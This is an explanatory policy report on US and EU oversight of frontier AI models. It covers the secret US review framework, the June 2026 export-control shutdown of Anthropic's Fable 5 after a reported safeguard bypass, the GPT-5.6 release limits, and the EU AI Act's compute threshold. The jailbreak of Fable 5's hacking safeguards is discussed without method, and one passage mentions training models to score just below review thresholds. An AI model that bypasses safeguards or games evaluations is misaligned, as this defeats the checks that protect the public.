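On October 30, the government refused that request too. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarized the government's list of what it was withholding. The list contains 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

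- The framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31.
- A draft executive order dated May 24, which the government cited as its record on the legal authority for the scheme.
- Emails to AI companies, and one Commerce Department letter, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. These 28 records date from June 25 to September 17.

The emails' dates suggest that officials were clearing partners for a covered model five weeks before they finished the framework. Whoever compiled the list may have applied the term "covered model" later, but officials were evidently already choosing who got access.

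The government withheld the framework partly under the FOIA exemption for classified national security information. But on August 3, a White House official had suggested to Axios that the framework was unclassified, saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials may have classified the document later, or only parts of it may be classified. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by November 6.

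### Is the threshold vague or only secret?

The order's threshold is secret but could still be exact. The NSA might have decided, for example, that a model is covered once it completes a certain simulated attack in three of ten attempts. The August framework, by contrast, is apparently vague even to people who have been told what is in it. Even if it were published, companies and officials could still disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means.

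If the framework refers to the NSA's test, officials could tell each developer its model's result, which would settle whether the model is covered. If the framework isn't based on such a test, officials will have to judge each model separately, and secrecy will hide how consistent their judgments are.

### The argument over classification

The case for classifying the tests is strong. A realistic test of hacking skill might contain unrepaired software flaws or copies of the networks that run power stations, so publishing it would help attackers. Developers could also train their models on published problems, which would raise scores without making the models better at hacking. A developer that wanted to avoid a review might instead train a model to score just below the threshold.

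These reasons apply more to the test questions than to the general form of the threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute published the number of steps in its simulated network attack, an estimate of how long an expert would need, and how often each model succeeded. The NSA could describe its threshold in a similar way without revealing the network. Even a general description has drawbacks, because developers would learn what to stay below and foreign governments would learn what worries the United States.

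Critics object first to the lack of notice. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the government could widen or narrow its review without telling the public. A company planning a model a year ahead has no threshold to plan around. Large companies saw the framework in August, but Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed that preview and that groups from both left and right wanted the text published.

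The other objection is that outsiders can't check the government's decisions. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress cannot oversee rules it has not seen, that courts cannot review actions they cannot identify, and that a company left out of early access cannot find out why. The Center for American Progress fears the government could play favourites, for example by giving one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model but not the other's. Frazier and Rozenshtein also saw that officials could use trusted-partner status to pick winners. They still supported the May draft, because without it the government would get access through private arrangements with no stable rules.

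Some critics want to keep the tests secret but publish more of everything else. In a June letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Protect Democracy is asking for the framework, the participants and the criteria for access, but not for the classified tests or thresholds. Even if it wins, the public will not learn how capable a model must be to count as covered.

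## What happened when the US government restricted models without a published threshold?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days earlier, and officials needed another seven weeks to finish its voluntary framework, so the department used export controls, a much older power. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down worldwide. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials did not publish a level of danger that would justify a restriction in either case.

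### From release to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards to block dangerous hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic had said in April that it needed such safeguards before it could release a model this capable to the public, so by launching Fable 5 it in effect declared that it had met its own condition. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and the government had not objected.

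On the evening of June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Nolan (2026) wrote in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or at the White House's request. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

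Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees and US allies. The European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

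Commerce eased the ban on June 26 by letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. It withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1.

### How export law reached an AI model

Export controls let a government decide which goods, software and technical information may go to which foreign countries and people. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on items with both civilian and military uses. A company may need a licence to export a controlled item.

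Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, if a company in San Francisco gives controlled source code to a French engineer on a work visa, the law treats the company as having sent the code to France.

BIS usually changes its rules by publishing them, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies the company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without a public proposal or comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign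 national in the world.

Commerce gave two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the public record gave some factual support for the concern about foreign intelligence services, but knew of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country.

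Using a model over the internet also probably does not count as an export. The user sends a request and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked the power to restrict it.

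Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's possible reply that access might eventually transfer the technology itself, because a foreign laboratory could put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. But the regulations already exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make handing over object code an export, distillation probably does not make ordinary access one either.

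Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested another argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He pointed out that a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build or use tools for cyberattacks. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers.

Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least "facially plausible", while the Harvard Law Review called the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain". A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government withdrew the controls a week later.

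### What standard did the letters set?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed three letters to Anthropic in June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints a Bloomberg report on the first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second, and Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes the third.

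| Date | Effect | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Anthropic needs a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access | None beyond the laws cited |
| June 26 | No licence needed to give Mythos 5 to listed organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees | "Appropriate safeguards" are in place |
| June 30 | No licence needed for either model | A new evaluation of "diversion risks", and Anthropic's commitments |

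In the first letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The regulation he cited contains a standard, "unacceptable risk", but that standard concerns who might obtain the technology and what they would do with it. Lutnick did not say what had made the risk unacceptable or what would make it acceptable again.

Lutnick did not define "appropriate safeguards" in the second letter either. The phrase probably referred to who would have access rather than to built-in safeguards, because the letter lifted the controls on Mythos 5, which had fewer of them, and kept the controls on Fable 5. Mythos 5 was going to organisations on a list, which Lutnick could change "at any time", whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

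Baran reports that in the third letter, Commerce recorded Anthropic's agreement to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how to release current and future models, and disclose any malicious use. Commerce could bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. According to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), Anthropic had also agreed to keep Mythos 5 within approved US organisations. The limit on Mythos 5 therefore remained after the licence requirement ended, as part of a private agreement. Other developers could learn from the letters what Anthropic had promised, but not how capable a model has to be, or how weak its safeguards, before Commerce steps in.

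### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who still co-chaired a presidential council on science and technology, gave the fullest public version of the administration's case. He wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces part of the account, which Sacks introduced as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, not as an official finding.

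Anthropic replied that the evidence showed only a few minor flaws that were already publicly known. It also wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking skills. It argued that withdrawing a model over a narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

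Anthropic later gave details that outsiders could try to check. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

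On June 14, more than 100 cybersecurity leaders sided with Anthropic in an open letter led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. SC Media counted 126 signatures, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the bypass only gave users help reviewing code for security problems, which defenders need. Even some opponents of the ban criticized the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran, complained that some signatories had earlier presented Mythos's hacking skills as a threat and were now playing them down.

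Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the reported bypass gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere. They don't rule out that someone could have extended the bypass to reach more dangerous abilities. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set". The official was comparing the underlying models, while Anthropic was comparing what they had produced in one demonstration. Both could have been right, since Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. If so, the danger of Fable 5 depended on how much of this ability a bypass could release, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. On June 30, the day Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria, including how far it takes a user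 beyond existing tools and how many kinds of attack it helps with.

Anthropic fixed the bypass by training a new filter, which blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. This gives some support to the administration's complaint that Anthropic could have acted sooner. Officials let Fable 5 return even though the filter did not block every attempt, so they were not requiring perfect safeguards. Anthropic also said that the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI had found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is unclear what level of protection the old ones had failed to reach.

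### GPT-5.6

The next case began before the Anthropic case had ended. Two White House offices, which handle cyber policy and science policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. A source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026) that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

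OpenAI announced a limited preview of three models on June 26, the strongest of which was Sol. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was acting at the government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Sol had not crossed the Critical threshold for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself.

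The government was therefore asking for restrictions below the highest level in OpenAI's framework, and its comparison to Mythos was unclear. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with April's Mythos Preview on one test of exploit-building, but by June Anthropic had released the more powerful Mythos 5. A model could be "Mythos-like" because it matched Mythos Preview, yet still be well behind Mythos 5.

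Even a clear comparison with Mythos would not explain why the restriction covered Terra, the middle model. OpenAI described Terra as about as good as GPT-5.5, which was already public and which officials had not treated as a threat. Terra may have been better at hacking than its general performance suggested, or OpenAI may have wanted to launch the series together. If neither was the case, the restriction went further than its stated reason justified.

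CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, OpenAI announced that all three models would go on general release two days later.

### Was this a licensing system?

Executive Order 14409 said that its section on frontier models should not be read as authorising compulsory licences. Ten days later, Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreign users. This requirement was legally compatible with the order, which preserved agencies' other powers, but several commentators concluded that the government had created a licensing system anyway. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it "de facto" and "involuntary". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government would now force a model off the market if it thought the model too dangerous to release, but had no agreed threshold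 for making that decision. The article accepted that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objected to how arbitrarily officials had exercised it.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration gave OpenAI a "green light" for GPT-5.6. The White House rejected that description. An official said, "No such permission is required or granted", and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

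Accounts of the preview also differ on how much control the government had. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of about 20 partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. The emails naming cleared partners, which the government later refused to release, begin on June 25, the day before the preview. They make The Next Web's account more plausible, although they may be about another model.

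The critics' best evidence is the on-the-record testimony that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. When a member asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order, according to S&P Global (2026). In June, an anonymous official had told Axios that anything at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration.

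The White House was right that no known law required OpenAI to ask for permission. But its denial did not address export controls. Those controls had just removed a competitor's main product from the market, and Kessler then said they could be used again. A developer with a strong new model had good reason to act as if it needed permission. "De facto licensing" fairly describes that position, though the evidence comes from only two companies within about a month. The public doesn't know what would have happened if OpenAI had declined the request.

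OpenAI and Anthropic had to learn the conditions in meetings, whereas a company applying for an ordinary licence can usually read them in advance. The new arrangement was less demanding than formal licensing in one respect, because a model could go on sale without any review if officials did not notice it or did not consider it Mythos-like.

### Why did the government act against Anthropic?

Officials have said on the record that they restricted Fable 5 because it was risky. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns before the letter went out, Kessler testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said such assessments were CAISI's job. The government has not published an assessment from before June 12.

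The timing strongly suggests that Amazon's report was the immediate cause. Officials had known about the launch and allowed it, then acted within a day of hearing from Amazon. Speaking anonymously, they emphasized Anthropic's response as much as the bypass. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had taken the matter seriously and moved to fix the model or pause access, "this would have never happened". Another said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the dispute might end with an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". If these accounts are right, the government acted partly because of how Anthropic responded to officials' concerns, which no test of a model can measure.

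Fear of Chinese access may also have contributed. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without needing the threat. Semafor later reported, citing anonymous sources, that a group linked to China was suspected of using Amazon's bypass. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about Fable 5. Fear of Chinese access fits the legal grounds and Lutnick's references to "diversion" better than the bypass does, but it does not explain why the ban covered users in every allied country.

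Some commentators suspected retaliation. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes". After the shutdown, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Just Security reported the suspicion of retaliation without endorsing it, and said it was unclear why the controls applied only to Anthropic's models. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, could not tell whether the motive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

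Sacks and a White House official denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Their denials are weak evidence on their own, but other facts support them. The White House had recently been repairing relations with Anthropic. Kessler testified that the letter did not go through interagency review, so the Pentagon apparently had no formal say in it. The controls ended after 18 days, once Anthropic had built a new filter and made commitments. Officials also restricted a model from OpenAI, which had no quarrel with the Pentagon. The dispute probably did not cause the shutdown, but it may have made officials less willing to trust Anthropic when the company told them the bypass was minor.

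### Did Anthropic's warnings contribute?

As far as the published accounts show, officials did not cite Anthropic's April warning as a reason in any of the three letters, but officials and journalists did raise it in comments surrounding them. Sacks accused Anthropic of inconsistency, saying it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon and then dismissed a bypass that could unlock it. Axios wrote that Anthropic had been "spooking the Trump administration" with its own model's hacking abilities, though this was the reporters' judgment, not a quotation from an official.

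The warning's main effect was probably to make Mythos the standard of comparison. Officials described the models that worried them in terms of "the bar that Mythos set" and "Mythos-like" capability. Anthropic had publicly claimed that the model behind Fable 5 was exceptionally dangerous without safeguards. Once officials accepted that claim, doubts about the safeguards were enough for them to conclude that Fable 5 should be withdrawn. The claim also made it hard for Anthropic to argue that the underlying model was ordinary, though it could still argue that this bypass was harmless.

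Mythos's real abilities could have had the same effect without the warning, since the UK's AI Security Institute had tested them independently. How officials treated OpenAI's models helps separate the two explanations. They asked for limits on GPT-5.6 even though OpenAI had promised broad access within weeks and described the model as better at helping people fix flaws than at carrying out attacks. That suggests they were responding mainly to capability. Their treatment of GPT-5.5 is weak evidence that the warning mattered more, because they didn't restrict it even though it could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. But they may have left it alone because it was weaker than Mythos at building exploits, as Epoch AI's analysis had found.

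The cases are also not independent. By late June officials already had Mythos as a reference point and had just used export controls against its maker, so the response to GPT-5.6 cannot show what they would have done if Anthropic had never issued a warning. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Nolan that the directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models, which would leave officials with less information for deciding when a model is too dangerous.

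## How does the EU AI Act decide that a model poses systemic risk?

The European Union, unlike the US government, has published its threshold. The AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, places a general-purpose model in its strictest category, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", if the developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it or if the European Commission decides that it belongs there. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

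Under the EU AI Act, officials classify a model as posing systemic risk mainly by how capable it is, and nobody has to find it dangerous first. After that, the developer has to work out what risks the model poses.

### A number on top of a comparison

Article 3 of the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That impact must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the model. The European Commission's examples are lower barriers to making chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous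 models, and disinformation at scale. The definition sets no numerical threshold for harm, unlike California's SB 53, which uses figures of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but its developer can rebut that presumption. Recital 111, a paragraph of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and the figure as an "initial threshold". The number is therefore a proxy for comparing a model with the best models of the day.

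Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. GPT-4 is no longer close to the most advanced models, but a new model trained with the same number of operations would still be above the threshold.

### Calculating the compute

The usual estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

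Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU threshold but below the 10^26 used in US state laws. The table compares this model with three other invented models.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US states)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
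| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 1 trillion, of which 32 billion are active for each token | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The trillion-parameter model uses only some of its parameters for each token, a common design that saves computing power. Only those active parameters count towards N, so the largest model in the table needs the least training compute.

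Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether compute thresholds should count the computation used to generate synthetic training data. Recital 111 counts it, along with fine-tuning and other work meant to improve the model before deployment. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model had a 400-billion-parameter model generate 2 trillion tokens of the training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 1.6 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 1.06 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The recital does not mention failed stretches of training.

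### What the number misses

A developer can make a model more capable after training without adding to the count of training operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes two main ways. One is to use more computing power when people run the model, for example by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. The other is scaffolding, software that gives a model tools and memory and lets it work in a loop as an agent. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would require 10^26 training operations in a model that answers once might require only 10^24, well under the EU threshold, in a model that makes many attempts.

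Ansari also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how developers can stay below a training threshold. Besides using more compute after training, developers can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models or expand one into a larger model. Recital 111 would count some of this work if one company did all of it, but a complete count is harder when a company builds on another's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the 200-billion-parameter model above, the cutoff is 6 × 10^24 operations. A company could use half that amount to make the model much better at hacking without taking on a developer's duties under the guidelines.

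Recital 111 concedes part of the problem. It accepts that people may understand a model's full capabilities better only after its release.

Industry critics have the opposite complaint, that the threshold covers too many models. The technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called it "outdated" in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025), and wanted lawmakers to raise it. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. EU lawmakers amended other parts of the Act in July 2026, but the Commission's updated text of Article 51 still has the original figure.

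Raising the threshold would free developers of GPT-4-class models from duties that now seem excessive, but it would also leave more small, efficient models with dangerous capabilities below it. A single number cannot correct both errors, so the Act also lets the Commission designate models individually.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. A company that has planned a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations already knows its model will meet the condition, so the duty can arise before the model exists.

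The developer may argue in its notification that the model is an exception. Under Article 52, it argues that the model poses no systemic risk "although it meets that requirement", which seems to accept that the model is among the most capable. Under the Commission's FAQ, a developer can also argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, which is more useful if the model is an ordinary one that happens to be above 10^25. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

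The developer has to prove its case. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold and anything else that affects its capabilities, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). If the Commission rejects the developer's arguments, the stricter duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so arguing does not delay them. If it accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer.

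The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII. The opening items, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, cover the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The rest cover test results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues' *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), an outside study published by the Commission's research centre, examines this criterion.

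Annex XIII does not assign weights to the criteria or set a passing score. The Commission could designate a little-used model because it performs very well on tests, or a mediocre model because millions of people use it. This part of the procedure is a standard, and it gives EU officials about as much discretion as US officials had when they judged whether a model was "Mythos-like". But the EU criteria are public, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the category, without disclosing trade secrets or other confidential information.

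The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a designation by sending a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under *Article 90*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. It must give its reasons and describe the relevant facts. Article 52 mentions only alerts about a concrete risk as a basis for designation, so an alert based only on a model's capabilities might not be enough. This probably matters little in practice, because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

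### Where "match or exceed" came from

Governments were already using the comparison at the centre of the Act. On November 1, 2023, the EU and more than two dozen countries, including the United States and China, adopted the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in Britain. The declaration associated the "frontier" of AI with models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act about five weeks later.

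| Text | Date | Models it covers |
|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | Those more powerful overall than any released model, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Those that match or exceed "today's most advanced models" |
| EU AI Act | Agreed December 2023, in force August 2024 | Those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in" the most advanced models |
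| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | May 2024 | Those that match or exceed "the most advanced models" |
| US voluntary framework, as reported | August 2026 | "State-of-the-art" models that pose national security risks |

The distinctive phrase and the close dates are good evidence that the summit texts and the Act share a source. They do not show who borrowed from whom, since British officials were already using the phrase before the summit. Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview cannot have shaped the wording, which was in the Act two years before the model was announced. The US framework makes a similar comparison, but "state-of-the-art" is too common a term to show that its drafters copied anyone.

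Small differences in wording change what a definition covers. The word "today's" in the Bletchley comparison could refer to the models of November 2023, in which case many more models would meet the definition each year. The White House came closer to a fixed standard by naming models, while the Seoul and EU versions move with the state of the art. The EU's word "recorded" suggests that somebody must have measured the leading model's capabilities, but the Act does not specify who or with which test.

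It is also unclear whether a withheld model can raise the standard for other models. Article 3 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a model that has never left the laboratory probably does not count. A restricted release is harder to classify, because some customers have the model but most researchers cannot test it.

### The Code of Practice

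The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Companies that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that do not sign have to show the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

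The Code's safety and security chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people, for example through persuasion aimed at large populations

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their models might pose.

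For each named risk, the company defines its own "systemic risk tiers". It must base them on what the model can do, make them measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. It then explains how it decides whether the risk at each tier is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and later changes to the model. According to CMS, a signatory can place a model on the EU market only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable and will remain so after release.

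For example, a company could set a cyber tier at completing a simulated 32-step network attack in at least five of ten attempts, and the AI Office could check whether a model reaches it. But the Code does not require that test or that number of successes, so another company could choose eight successes on an easier network. The same model might then be acceptable under one company's tier and unacceptable under the other's, and both companies could have followed the Code. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification, but it has no official tier to compare with the company's.

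The requirement to make tiers measurable is still stricter than what many companies had accepted in their own frameworks. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has had no cyber threshold since February 2026, but Anthropic signed the Code, so it has to define cyber tiers for its EU framework. The public may not see these tiers in full, because the Code lets companies publish summaries.

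A company's framework carries legal weight in the EU, though less directly than in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. In the EU, the binding duty is the Act's requirement to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and the framework is the company's account of how it does so. If a signatory released a model that exceeded the company's own limit for acceptable risk, the AI Office could cite the framework as evidence that the company had breached that duty.

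The Code also requires the company to decide who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers four roles that each framework must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. Management must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. These rules make it easier to identify who judged a risk acceptable, but they do not limit which risks that person may accept.

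### What could a release warning do under the Act?

A release warning could become evidence at several stages, although the Act does not mention such warnings. A developer that announces that its model surpasses all others is in effect claiming high-impact capabilities. If the model is subject to the Act and the developer has not notified the Commission, the announcement suggests that the developer has missed a deadline. The Commission may designate a model once it "becomes aware" that it should have been notified of the model, and a public warning would make it aware. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* reproduces the part of the preamble that explains this power.

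The scientific panel could also cite a developer's warning in an alert. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard, and a developer's statement that its model finds and exploits flaws in every major operating system would probably meet it, especially if outside tests supported the claim. OpenAI's statement about GPT-2 would be weaker evidence because it was vaguer and did not identify a concrete risk that the panel could describe.

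The Commission could go further and designate a model largely because of a warning, since CMS thinks it can apparently do so without evaluating the model. But it would still have to consider the Annex XIII criteria, and a restricted release could count against designation under some of them. Only about 50 organisations used Mythos Preview, so it had almost no reach, and the case for designating it would have depended on its capabilities. CMS also thought a designation was unlikely to be productive.

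A designation would have added little for Mythos Preview. CMS saw little realistic doubt that the model met the test for systemic risk. It was less clear whether Anthropic had placed the model on the EU market, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on that.

### Does a restricted release count as placing a model on the market?

Article 3 defines "placing on the market" as first making a model available in the EU, which means supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A company can therefore place a model on the market without opening it to the public, for example by giving access to one business customer in Paris. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends the Act to developers outside the EU.

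Whether Project Glasswing met this definition in April depends on where and how the partners used Mythos Preview. Most of the named partners were American, but several have large operations in Europe. CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for pre-release research and development. But the partners were using the model to find flaws in their own products and were going to pay once their free use ran out, which resembles early commercial use more than prototyping.

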